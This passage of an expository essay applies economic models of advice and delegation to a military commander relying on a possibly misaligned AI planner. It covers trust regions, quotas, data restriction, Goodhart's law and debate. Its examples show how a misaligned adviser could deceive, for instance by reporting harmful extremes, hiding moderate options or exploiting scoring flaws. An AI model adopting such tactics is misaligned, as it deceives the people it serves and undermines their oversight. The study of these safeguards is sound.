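Dworczak and Smolin prove that with $N$ states the threshold always lies between $1/N$ and 1/2, and that every value in this range occurs for some adviser. The threshold never exceeds 1/2 because a misaligned adviser can cancel only so much of an honest one's influence. Each honest report would move a trusting listener some distance from her prior. To make all messages worthless, the misaligned adviser has to offset each of these moves with an equal and opposite one. Both advisers have the same beliefs to work with, so the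 misaligned adviser's influence is at most $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the honest one's. When $\alpha$ is above 1/2, this ratio is below 1, and the misaligned adviser can't cancel everything.

The threshold is low when the truth has no single opposite. A planner that knows the attack will come along route 3 can't report "the reverse of route 3", so it has to spread its lies over the other routes. Dworczak and Smolin also give an example where the adviser's beliefs are spread evenly in all directions around a central point. A misaligned adviser can then report the exact opposite of what it believes, and the threshold is 1/2 however many states there are. So a complicated situation doesn't by itself make a dubious adviser useful.

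The kind of decision matters too. Above the threshold, the theorem guarantees a gain only to a decision-maker who can use any information, however slight. Suppose there are twenty routes, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and the commander gains 1 if she guards the right route and nothing otherwise. Following the planner raises her chance of success from 5 to 20 percent. But if she loses 1 by guarding the wrong route, and can also keep the reserve where it is, her payoffs are the same as in the north-or-south example, and she again needs $\alpha$ above 1/2.

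When she has only two actions and no information of her own, the best rule is almost always to trust everything or nothing. Suppose she can commit the whole reserve or hold it back. Let $G$ be her expected gain from committing in just those cases where an honest planner would favor it, and $L$ her expected loss from committing in all the others. She should follow the planner if

$$\alpha>\frac{\max(G,L)}{G+L}.$$

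Suppose a heavy attack has probability 0.4, and committing gains her 1 against a heavy attack and loses her 1 against a light one. Then $G=0.4$, $L=0.6$ and the threshold is 0.6. If a heavy attack has probability 0.05, the threshold is 0.95. Without advice she would hold back, so the planner can help her only by telling her to commit when the attack is heavy. Light attacks are now nineteen times as likely as heavy ones, so a misaligned planner has far more chances to harm her with that advice than an aligned planner has to help her.

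### How wide is the trust region?

Now let her commit any share again, with even odds of a heavy attack, and suppose that the planner's belief is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. By symmetry she trusts reports between $1-h$ and $h$ for some $h$. A misaligned planner does the most harm by getting an action as far as possible from its own belief. If it believes less than 1/2 it gets her to commit $h$, and if it believes more than 1/2 it gets her to commit $1-h$. (In general, the switching point depends on how sharply her best payoff curves at different beliefs. With a squared loss the curvature is constant, so it is the midpoint.)

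Two kinds of planner therefore lead her to commit $h$: an aligned one with a belief above $h$ and a misaligned one with a belief below 1/2. The average belief in this mixture has to equal $h$. If it were higher, she would do better to commit more, and if it were lower, less. So

$$h=\frac{\alpha\,\frac{1-h^2}{2}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac18}{\alpha(1-h)+(1-\alpha)\,\frac12}.$$

Multiplying out gives $4\alpha h^2-4(1+\alpha)h+(1+3\alpha)=0$, and the root between 1/2 and 1 is

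$$h=\frac{(1+\alpha)-\sqrt{1+\alpha-2\alpha^2}}{2\alpha}.$$

This is 1/2 at $\alpha=1/2$, so she trusts nothing beyond her prior, and 1 at $\alpha=1$, where she trusts everything. For $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1, her expected losses when the misaligned planner does its worst are as follows.

| Alignment probability $\alpha$ | Reports she trusts | Share of honest reports she clips | Loss with clipping | Loss if she takes all reports at face value |
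|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 90% | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 72% | 0.233 | 0.313 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 48% | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 16% | 0.172 | 0.173 |

Acting alone, she loses 0.25. If she knew the planner was honest, she would still lose 0.167, because the planner itself is often unsure. Taking reports at face value is worse than ignoring them unless $\alpha$ is above about 0.86. Even when $\alpha$ is 0.99, she treats a report of certainty as a probability of 0.92, because honest planners in this example are seldom nearly certain, while a misaligned one would always claim to be if she believed it.

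Dworczak and Smolin find the same limits in a medical example. A doctor decides whether to order more tests after interviewing a patient and reading an AI's estimate from an x-ray. If $\alpha$ is 0.75 and the AI puts the probability of disease at 0.99, the doctor treats this as 0.64, and orders tests only if the interview alone would have put the probability above 0.36. The AI's estimate is never enough without some support from the interview. When it becomes more important to act correctly on a sick patient, the doctor trusts high estimates more and low ones less. More generally, the region shifts toward beliefs at which new information changes the best action least.

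In this model, the doctor should also withhold the interview results from the AI. The doctor can combine the two sources without the AI's help, and a misaligned AI that knew the results could tailor its lie to them.

### Handing over the decision

Clipping relies on the decision-maker keeping the final choice, which she can't do when there are too many decisions to make one at a time. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask how a designer should delegate such decisions to an AI that either maximizes or minimizes her payoff. She can't check the AI's reasoning, but she can count how many people it treats and choose which data it sees.

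Suppose the commander has many outposts in similar positions. Reinforcing an outpost is worth 1 at 80 percent of them and $-1$ at the other 20 percent, where it would draw troops into an ambush. Only the planner can tell which are which. If the commander acts alone, she reinforces them all and gets an average of $0.8-0.2=0.6$ per outpost.

If she gives the planner a free hand, an aligned one reinforces only the outposts that would benefit, for a payoff of 0.8. A misaligned one reinforces only those that would be harmed, for $-0.2$. She can limit the damage by setting a quota: the planner must reinforce exactly 80 percent of the outposts but can choose which. The best case is still 0.8. In the worst case, the planner reinforces every outpost that would be harmed, but has to fill the rest of the quota with ones that benefit. Then 60 percent of all outposts benefit and 20 percent are harmed,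 for a payoff of 0.4.

| Arrangement | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| She reinforces every outpost | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The planner chooses freely | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| The planner fills a quota of 80% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| The planner fills a quota of 89% with restricted data | 0.71 | 0.52 |

With the 80 percent quota, she can gain 0.2 or lose 0.2 compared with acting alone. Fudenberg and Liang call the best available combinations of best-case and worst-case outcomes the *risk-reward frontier*. They prove that when the AI's data are unrestricted, the frontier has this one-for-one slope whatever the success rate. She should therefore rely on the planner only if she gives the best case more weight than the worst.

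Restricting the planner's data improves the terms, as the last row shows. Because most outposts benefit from reinforcement, the planner is useful for finding the few that don't. It doesn't need to know which outposts are certain to benefit, and a misaligned planner would use that knowledge to leave them out. So she withholds or blurs data until no outpost can look more than 89 percent likely to benefit, but lets the planner see any data that could show reinforcement would do harm. (For equal weights on the two cases, the best limit is $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.894$, which is also the best quota.) She now stands to gain 0.106 or lose 0.083. For a group that reinforcement usually harms, she would do the reverse and let the planner see anything that could identify a clear benefit.

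With restricted data, she relies on the planner in a group with success rate $p$ if her weight on the worst case is below

$$\frac{1}{1+2\,|p-\tfrac12|}.$$

For $p=0.8$, the cutoff is 0.625. In Fudenberg and Liang's medical illustration, three age groups have success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, and their cutoffs are 0.90, 0.71 and 0.56. A cautious designer therefore first delegates decisions about the group whose success rate is closest to one half. She can restrict the data so that even the worst choice of patients from that group has a success rate near one half, and treating them does little harm on average.

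These weights are not quite alignment probabilities. The designer knows only each group's success rate and the limits on the data, so the best case also assumes the most useful data those limits allow, and the worst case assumes the most harmful.

Fudenberg and Liang also compare delegation with a form of advice in which the AI reports success probabilities and the designer treats everyone whose reported probability is at least one half. This is never better than the quota and may be worse, because a misaligned AI can now affect how many people the designer treats as well as which ones. The fourth standard conclusion, that delegating beats asking, therefore holds here only when well-designed delegation is compared with a designer who takes reports at face value. A designer who clipped the reports might do better.

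### When some preferences can be ruled out

Often the commander knows enough to rule out some misaligned planners. She may be confident that the planner prefers larger commitments in needier sectors, even if she doesn't know whether it commits too much, too little or too evenly. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2014) shows how a principal can use this knowledge when there are many decisions to make at once. The principal knows only that the agent's preferences belong to some set, and chooses the rules that do best under the worst preferences in that set.

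If the agent could have any preference that favors higher actions in higher states, the best rule is to let it only rank the cases. The commander fixes a list of commitments in advance, and the planner decides which sector gets each one. Even a planner that wants to send as much as possible to every sector will assign the largest commitment to the neediest. Frankel calls this *aligned delegation* because every possible type of agent behaves as if it shared the principal's preferences.

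Suppose there are $N$ sectors whose needs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The commander sets the commitments at $1/(N+1)$, $2/(N+1)$ and so on, which are the average needs of the sectors ranked lowest, second lowest and upward. Her expected loss per sector is then

$$\frac{1}{6(N+1)}.$$

With one sector, her loss is 0.0833, the same as if she acted alone. With eleven sectors, it is 0.0139, even though she doesn't know the planner's bias. That is slightly less than the 0.0144 she would lose by letting a planner with a known bias of 0.12 choose freely.

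If she knows that the bias is the same in every sector, but not how large it is, she can do better with a budget, where she fixes the total and lets the planner divide it. The planner can't raise all the commitments together, so its bias cancels out. If she lets individual commitments go a little below 0 or above 1, her loss per sector is $1/(12N)$, which is 0.0076 with eleven sectors. A budget works badly with a planner that prefers to even out the commitments or concentrate them in a few sectors, and the ranking rule protects her against both.

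Neither rule protects her from a planner outside the set. An alien planner would rank the sectors by something irrelevant, such as vehicle movements at night. A hostile one would rank them in reverse order, and with two sectors this doubles the loss she would have had if she acted alone.

*Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) also limits what the principal knows. She knows which action the agent likes best in each state but not how it ranks the others, so she can't predict what it will do if she forbids its favorite. Suppose she lets the planner commit 0.3 or less, or 0.7 or more, and its favorite is 0.5. It might choose 0.3 or 0.7, and she has to plan for whichever is worse for her. If she also permits the values in between, it chooses 0.5, which is at least as good for her as the worse of those two. The best set of permitted actions therefore has no gaps. When the agent chooses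 a single quantity, that set is an interval, so the ceiling of 0.88 that suited a planner with a known bias of 0.12 remains the best rule.

When a decision involves more than one quantity, uncertainty about the agent's second choices can lead the principal to give it more discretion or less. In an example in Alonso and colleagues' 2025 slides, the agent's favorite is a point on a disk of radius 1, and the principal prefers a point in the same direction but only a fraction $\lambda$ as far from the center. If she knows how the agent ranks the other points given its favorite, and its favorites are spread evenly over the disk, she confines it to a smaller disk of radius $\lambda/(2-\lambda)$, which is 0.43 for $\lambda=0.6$ and 0.25 for $\lambda=0.4$. If she doesn't know the ranking, she gives the agent complete freedom when $\lambda$ is above one half and none when it is below. An agent whose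 ranking she doesn't know, if confined to the smaller disk, might choose a point on its edge far from the direction she prefers.

If the principal and the agent agree on enough aspects of a decision, the principal should leave the agent free on every aspect, including the contested ones, because restrictions on those could distort the agent's choices on the rest.

The commander may not even know the planner's favorite action. Alonso and colleagues find that there is still an optimal set of permitted actions with no gaps when the commander knows only a range of actions the favorite could be. If that range includes every action, she has to expect the worst permitted action in every state, so she does best to permit only one, which is the same as deciding alone.

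Assuming the worst about the world is much less restrictive than assuming the worst about the adviser. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) and *Delegation without Priors* both drop the probabilities over states but keep a known bias. *Delegation without Priors* minimizes the principal's largest regret, her greatest shortfall from what she could have achieved, and lets her draw the set of permitted actions at random. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, the principal gives the agent its favorite action at low states if the bias is small enough there and grows with the state. Knowing the bias helps because it also determines the worst case. In the running example, the commander loses 0.0144 in every state under unlimited delegation, but can lose as much as 0.25 if she always commits half the reserve.

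### What the caution costs

Dworczak and Smolin justify their worst-case criterion by the decision-maker's inability to rule out any output a misaligned AI might produce, not by assuming that the AI is hostile. This is reasonable, but an AI with an alien objective has no particular aim of hurting the commander, so she gives up some of the benefit of its advice for protection she may not need.

To see how much, return to the planner with evenly spread beliefs and $\alpha=0.75$. Suppose a misaligned planner in fact reports a random number unrelated to the attack. A Bayesian who knew this would move every report a quarter of the way toward one half. The table gives her expected loss under this rule and the others.

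| How she uses reports | If misaligned reports are random | If misaligned reports are as harmful as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Takes them at face value | 0.208 | 0.313 |
| Discounts them as partly random | 0.203 | 0.273 |
| Clips them to the trust region | 0.215 | 0.233 |

In this example, clipping protects her against hostile planners and loses fairly little if misaligned planners are random. In the random case, it leaves her about 0.012 worse off than the best rule would. If they are hostile, it leaves her 0.040 better off than that rule, which would then make her worse off than if she had never asked.

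It can be much more expensive when the planner is warning of something rare. Suppose the chance of a heavy attack is 1 in 100, the planner always knows whether one is coming, and $\alpha$ is 0.9. In the worst case, a misaligned planner raises the alarm whenever there is no attack. The probability that a warning is true is then

$$\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.99}\approx0.083,$$

and under the robust rule she commits 8 percent of the reserve. If misaligned planners raised the alarm at random one time in a hundred, a warning would be true 90 percent of the time, and she should commit nearly everything. For the robust rule to treat a warning as more likely true than false, $\alpha$ has to exceed 0.99, or in general one minus the probability of the event.

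The strongest objection to clipping is that people might want a superior adviser mainly for the surprising warning that nobody else would have given, and the robust rule discounts exactly that warning. But the pessimism is less far-fetched than it looks. Suppose the misaligned planner isn't hostile and merely scores higher the more troops she commits. It raises the alarm every time, and a warning is then true only 9 percent of the time, almost the same as in the worst case. The random planner is the harmless exception, but she has no evidence that hers is random.

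Dworczak and Smolin also suggest that when a report falls outside the trust region, the decision-maker can send the case for further tests, a second reading or explicit human approval before acting. If her planner is honest, the commander would have to do this for only 1 report in 100. This helps only if someone can check the report in time.

The model also requires the commander to know what an honest planner's reports would look like. If the planner's beliefs are evenly spread and $\alpha=0.9$, she clips a report of certainty to 0.76. If the planner always knew the state, a misaligned one would reverse its reports, and she should treat the same report as 0.9. The better informed the planner usually is, the more weight she should give its extreme reports, so she needs to judge how much it knows to set the edge of her trust region. She has some room for error in $\alpha$, since clipping at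 0.76 still does slightly better than ignoring the planner if $\alpha$ is actually 0.75.

A harder problem is how to interpret $\alpha$. In this model an aligned adviser reports its belief exactly, so a planner that adds 0.02 to every probability counts as misaligned, and the rule guards against it as if it might report anything. Taken literally, this definition makes $\alpha$ close to zero for almost any real system, although most departures from exact reporting might be harmless. The commander could count small departures as honest and accept a small error in her guarantee, but she would have to know how small they are. Fudenberg and Liang also assume that the AI is either wholly for the designer or wholly against, and they leave partial alignment as an open question.

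## What if the adviser is far more competent than the decision-maker?

In the standard model, the adviser already sees the state exactly and makes no mistakes in reasoning. An AI planner with much better data than a human staff therefore still fits the model's assumptions, if anything better than the staff would.

A less informed adviser can even be more useful to the commander. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) adds a chance that the adviser knows nothing and prefers low actions. Suppose the planner has a known bias of 0.20. It says "low" when the right share is below 0.10 and "high" otherwise, and the commander's expected loss is 0.0608. If one planner in ten is instead ignorant and always says "low", she responds to "low" with 0.24 instead of 0.05, so an informed planner is willing to say it for shares up to 0.23. The two messages then divide the range more evenly,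 and her expected loss falls to 0.0539. If the ignorant planner prefers high actions, she does worse than with a planner that is certain to be informed.

The standard model leaves out the gap in understanding between adviser and decision-maker. It assumes that the decision-maker knows all the possible states and actions, and could choose correctly by herself if she knew the actual state. A far more competent adviser may recommend plans she could not have thought of, know of possibilities she is unaware of, and produce results she cannot judge even afterwards.

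### A wider choice of plans

Suppose the planner generates $n$ plans and the commander carries out the one it scores highest. Let $M$ be a plan's score and $G$ its value to her. Across plans, both follow a standard normal distribution, so an average plan is worth 0, and their correlation is $\rho$. Then

$$G=\rho M+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ has mean zero and is independent of $M$. Selecting on $M$ leaves the average of $Z$ at zero, so the value she expects from the chosen plan is

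$$E[G]=\rho\,E[\max(M_1,\dots,M_n)].$$

The expected maximum is 1.54 for 10 plans, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 2.92 | 4.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.46 | −0.97 | −1.46 |

The planner's value to the decision-maker depends on its competence multiplied by its alignment with her, $\rho$. If $\rho$ is zero, the planner is useless to her however many plans it can search, and if $\rho$ is negative, a better planner does her more harm.

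When $\rho$ is positive, competence can make up for much misalignment. A planner with $\rho=0.5$ that searches 1,000 plans gives her 1.62, slightly more than a perfectly aligned one that searches ten. If she can think of five plans herself and judge them perfectly, that gives her 1.16, so she should follow a planner that searches ten plans only if $\rho$ is above 0.76. The threshold falls to 0.36 for 1,000 plans and 0.24 for a million.

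### When the highest score is a bad sign

With normal distributions, the planner's scores are as good a guide to extraordinary plans as to ordinary ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens to a goal as someone selects ever harder on an imperfect measure of it. In the normal case, the expected goal keeps rising in proportion to the score required, even though goal and score become nearly uncorrelated among the top scorers. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

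Now suppose the planner scores ordinary plans exactly as the commander would, but one plan in a thousand exploits a flaw in its scoring. Such a plan gets a score of 10 and is worth −5 to her. Across randomly chosen plans the correlation is still 0.89, so the normal rule predicts that the best of 1,000 plans will be worth about 2.9. The true figures are:

| Plans searched | Chance that a flawed plan is among them | Expected value to the commander |
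|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.47 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.97 |

More search helps the decision-maker at first and then hurts her badly. If she checked 100 random plans to see whether she agreed with the planner's scores, she would have a 90 percent chance of missing the flaw.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the score and the goal, or how often they differ by a very large amount. If the discrepancy is normally distributed and independent of the goal, selection does almost no damage. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, harder selection eventually lowers the goal's value. For thick tails, the paper's rule of thumb is that when the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, being choosier than the top half can be counterproductive.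 Picking from the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995, and by the same formula, picking the best of 1,000 plans would require about 0.9999995.

The damage can be worse when the size of the error depends on the goal. In one version of Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, plans are worth 1 on average, and the largest scoring errors tend to be on the worst plans. Plans that score above 20 are worth about 0.0025 on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected value falls without limit.

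It is unclear which case describes a real planner. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the training objective is at best a proxy for the true one, which guarantees some discrepancy but doesn't determine how thick its tail is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect thick tails where an algorithm changes the environment it acts in, and a war plan does change it. The commander could limit how many plans the planner searches, much as she could set it a quota or restrict its data, but she would need to know roughly how many it can search before the value of the chosen plan starts to fall.

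### When should she hand over every decision?

A planner as capable as this could take many other decisions for her too. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, define deferring to an expert as preferring to give it power of attorney, so that it makes any decision using its own beliefs in place of yours. They prove that if the two share an objective, this preference is equivalent to a condition called *total trust*. The decision-maker totally trusts an expert if, whenever she learns that it expects some quantity $X$ to be at least $t$, she expects the same:

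$$E_\pi[X\mid \mathbb{E}(X)\ge t]\;\ge\;t .$$

Here $E_\pi$ is her expectation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expert's. The condition has to hold for every quantity and every $t$.

She can have total trust in the planner without adopting its probabilities. Suppose she thinks a heavy attack is as likely as a light one. She knows the planner will give a heavy attack a probability of 80 percent if the attack is heavy and 10 percent if it is light. If she heard "80 percent", she would be certain of a heavy attack, so she regards the planner as too cautious. But its probabilities are always closer to the truth than her own 50 percent, so she would rather let it place any bet for her than bet on her own estimate.

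Overconfidence is more serious. Suppose the planner's 99 percent forecasts are right only 90 percent of the time. She would still let it decide whether to take an even bet, but not a bet that gains 1 if the attack is heavy and loses 50 if it isn't. The planner would accept that second bet, and she would expect to lose 4.1.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, let the objectives differ as well. They prove that the commander should be willing to delegate every decision only if the planner would share any preference she had between two acts after learning exactly what it believes and what its objective is, whatever those turned out to be. The theorem assumes that the planner is certain of its own beliefs and objective, and that the range of possible acts is rich enough.

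A decision built around a single disagreement shows why. Suppose that, for one possible combination of the planner's beliefs and objective, the decision-maker would prefer act $A$ and the planner would choose $B$. The planner is given two options. If it has that combination, the first leads to $A$ and the second to $B$. Otherwise, both lead to the same result. The planner's choice therefore matters only when it would choose $B$, which she likes less, so she would do better to pick the first option herself.

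Any bias at all therefore rules out universal delegation. Given a choice between "the right share" and "the right share plus 0.001", a planner with a bias of 0.001 always takes the larger one. In the running example, the decision-maker loses only a millionth, which is still a failure under the theorem. But universal delegation also covers decisions in which a slight difference in objectives matters enormously, and she can't assume that a general-purpose planner will never face one.

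The decision-maker can delegate a narrower set of decisions under much weaker conditions. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, every decision is whether to accept a bet that gains $1-x$ if it rains and loses $x$ if it doesn't. The decision-maker puts the chance of rain at 50 percent. The expert will say 60 percent if it is going to rain and 40 percent if it isn't. When $x$ is below 0.4 or above 0.6, the two make the same choice. In between, the expert is always right, while she would be right half the time. She should therefore delegate whatever $x$ turns out to be, although at $x=0.9$ the expert will turn down the bet even when it forecasts 60 percent, a forecast that would have told her it was going to rain and led her to accept.

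When the objectives differ, she has to weigh the value of the expert's knowledge against the loss from its misalignment. In another of their examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and she gets the contents if someone opens it. She gets 2 on average by always opening it. An expert that can rule out one of the two wrong values would get her 2.33 on average if it shared her objective. If the expert's payoff from opening the box is instead either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability, delegating to it gets her only 1.92, so she should keep the decision.

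An expert may also have access to better decisions, which Herrmann and colleagues call its *reach*. In their example, a decision-maker faces one of three boxes at random and earns 0.67 on average. An expert with the same beliefs and objective can also reach two better boxes, and averages 1.90. The decision-maker should delegate even if the expert charges her 1.20. Even a hostile expert is worth using if the worst option it can reach is better than her best. But a wider reach may also include far worse options than any she could choose herself.

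### Options she has never heard of

Herrmann and colleagues' decision-maker can at least assign probabilities to what the expert might do. A decision-maker who is unaware of a possibility hasn't conceived of it, so she can't assign it even a low probability. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal who is unaware of some of the available actions. The agent first decides which of these to reveal. The principal then lists the actions the agent may take, and can list only those she knows of. The agent then learns the state and picks an action from the list.

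Suppose the planner's options are force packages of different sizes, and its known bias is 0.12. If the commander knew of every package, she would permit everything up to 0.88 of the reserve. The planner does best by hiding the packages between about 0.78 and 0.98 and revealing the rest. She then permits the 0.98 package too, because stopping at 0.78 would leave her with too few troops in the heaviest attacks and 0.98 is the next package she knows of. Her expected loss rises from 0.0121 to 0.0136, while the planner's falls from 0.0046 to 0.0016.

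An adviser with a known bias thus gains by showing the decision-maker extreme options and hiding moderate ones. Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors and found that less knowledgeable ones reported being offered fewer products and perceived those products as more extreme. The adviser gains more from hiding options when its bias is larger. It gains nothing if the decision-maker already knows of the action she would have chosen as her limit. Hiding moderate options also wouldn't work in the same way if she merely doubted that they were available, since she could permit them in case they were.

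The wording of her orders also matters. If the commander lists only what the planner may not do, it has no reason to tell her about options she hasn't thought of, because it is already free to use them. A list of permitted actions at least excludes the ones she doesn't know about. She can also let the planner propose further options once it knows the state, and Auster and Pavoni find conditions under which this benefits her.

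*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) considers a buyer, such as a government buying a new weapon system, that hasn't thought of some of the costs a contractor might have. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, every high-cost contractor brings them up, because otherwise the offer wouldn't cover the contractor's expenses. But if the buyer has overlooked only low costs, no contractor mentions them, so the buyer remains unaware of possibilities that would justify paying less.

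A decision-maker who has never thought of a certain kind of evidence can't infer from the adviser's silence that it is concealing such evidence, as she might if she knew to expect it. Francetich and Schipper note that earlier work by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper shows this.

Even after an honest disclosure, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what probability she should give a possibility she has only just heard of. Francetich and Schipper assume that she keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities she can't rule out. If she thought an attack from the north twice as likely as one from the south, and the planner then mentions the sea, north stays twice as likely as south, but the probability of an attack by sea is still undetermined. They also give up the usual equilibrium concepts, since people in a novel situation have no established convention about how to behave.

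Rewarding disclosure may help. In Piermont's *Iterated Revelation* (2023), the expert reveals new possibilities over several rounds, and the decision-maker proposes a new contract after each one. She makes sure that the expert never does worse by continuing than by stopping earlier, which requires her to know what the expert values.

### Results she cannot judge afterwards

If the commander follows the planner's advice to commit 90 percent of the reserve and the sector holds, she still doesn't know whether 50 percent would have been enough. Economists call a product or service a *credence good* when the seller knows better than the buyer what quality the buyer needs. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples.

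Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, model a customer with either a minor or a major problem. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor one, and an expensive treatment fixes both. The customer discovers a mistake only after getting the cheap treatment for a major problem. A customer who gets the expensive treatment can't tell whether it was necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

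They also find conditions under which the market makes experts honest:

- All customers have the same chance of a major problem and value a cure equally.
- A customer who gets a diagnosis is committed to being treated by the same expert.
- Either the customer can verify which treatment the expert provided, or the expert is liable for providing a cheap treatment that doesn't work. Both may hold.

When customers can verify which treatment they received, an expert will be honest if prices make both treatments equally profitable. Suppose a cure is worth 10 to the customer, the treatments cost the expert 2 and 6, diagnosis is free, and 30 percent of problems are major and need the expensive treatment. If the expensive treatment earned a higher profit, the expert would always provide it. Customers would expect this and pay at most 10, leaving a profit of 4. If the cheap treatment earned more, the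 expert would always provide that instead. It would cure only 70 percent of customers, so they would pay at most 7, leaving a profit of 5. With equal profits, the expert treats everyone correctly and can earn an average of 6.8 per customer, so even a monopolist would choose to be honest.

The commander can meet some of these conditions, since she commits to following the plan and can count the troops that actually move. But customers in the model know the expert's costs and can work out its incentives from the posted prices. The commander has no equivalent information about the planner's objective. If its designers scored it on whether engaged sectors hold, "overtreatment" always raises its score. Liability wouldn't help, because it penalizes only treatments that fail.

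Equal profits also leave the expert indifferent between honesty and fraud. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert treats the customer properly, and note that a small sense of guilt would have the same effect. Without that guilt, the expert's honesty is as fragile as an alien planner's advice, which also depended on indifference.

### Does agency theory already cover this gap?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that fears about very capable agents conflict with what economists know about agency. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured proxies so effectively that people gradually lose control. In economics, an *agency rent* is what an agent earns because others can't see everything it knows and does. Hanson reads Christiano as predicting that these rents and related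 failures will grow so fast with AI's abilities that people end up much worse off.

In agency models, many things make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy outcomes and easy coordination between agents, but according to Hanson, greater intelligence isn't one of them. Most of these models already assume perfectly rational agents, who typically earn modest rents. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would be better off choosing less capable ones. The burden of argument should therefore fall on those who think AI is radically different.

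Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson surveyed the principal-agent literature in 2020 and concluded that it offers little evidence either way. Most of its models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out an AI doing something catastrophic that nobody foresaw. After an extensive search and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Results are also sensitive to small changes in assumptions, and most models assume that someone can enforce the contract. Christiano told them that the scenario doesn't require unusually high agency rents. Carlier and Davidson doubted that modeling a principal who is unaware of some actions would teach anyone much, because the harm would follow directly from whatever the modeler assumed the principal had overlooked.

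Hanson replied that real agency relationships are full of unawareness. If models without it failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to build models that include it. He said critics therefore had to argue either that unawareness of AI differs greatly in kind or scale, or that such models would be useful, in which case they should build some. Carlier and Davidson's side accepted that the more extreme scenarios involve a much larger gap than ordinary human cases, and that this counts somewhat against those scenarios, but thought a sudden and massive difference in intelligence would naturally produce such a gap.

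Hanson is right that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent dangerous. The child monarch is like a commander with a positive $\rho$ and well-behaved tails, who benefits from a wider search. But the example assumes both conditions, which are in doubt with an AI. A regent also shares most of a child's basic needs and has to live among other adults who can object. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agency theory and agency law both developed around human agents.

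Later work on unawareness has partly met Hanson's challenge. It isn't obvious in advance that an agent would hide moderate options and reveal extreme ones, so Carlier and Davidson were probably too pessimistic about what we could learn from such models. The losses in Auster and Pavoni's model are modest, as Hanson would expect, but partly because the agent can take only actions that the principal has listed. The commander can't learn from any model of this kind whether her planner has a disastrous option that she has failed to imagine.

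### Claims that are easier to check than to find

The gap in competence hardly matters for claims that the commander can easily check. The commander can test the planner's claim that 2,021 is 43 times 47 by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing the planner's objectives and even if they are alien or hostile. A route that visits twelve depots on one tank of fuel may be hard to find, but checking it takes only a few additions.

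*Interactive proofs* extend this to some claims that nobody can check just by reading the answer. Suppose the planner says that two aerial photographs differ, but they look identical to her. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one, shows it to the planner, and asks which it is. If the planner is right 20 times in a row, she can be almost certain that the photographs differ, even though she can't see how. If they were identical, the planner could only guess, and its chance of getting all 20 right would be less than one in a million.

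In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which one won. Suppose one system claims that White can force a win from a chess position within 20 moves, counting both sides. If there are about 30 legal moves at each turn, the judge could never examine all $30^{20}$ lines of play. But if the other system tries its best to refute the claim, the two can play out a single line, and the judge only has to check 20 moves and the final position. In theory, a judge with limited time can settle far harder questions this way than by reading one system's argument.

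A war plan contains some claims of this kind. The commander can check whether a bridge will carry her tanks, whether the fuel adds up, and whether two columns need the same road at the same hour. These checks are worth making because they can rule out a bad plan. But the plan's value usually depends on a claim like "the enemy will pull back if we take the ridge". She can't inspect a final position, no rules limit the enemy's moves, and an opposing system can only offer a different prediction. She could test the claim by taking the ridge, but by then she has already committed the troops. Even if the enemy pulls back, she won't know whether it would have done so anyway.

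## What if the adviser can predict how the decision-maker reasons?

A planner with access to years of the commander's orders might forecast how she will respond to any message. This ability gives the planner no added advantage in the standard models, which already assume it. In equilibrium, the planner knows the commander's whole strategy, and her strategy takes that knowledge into account.

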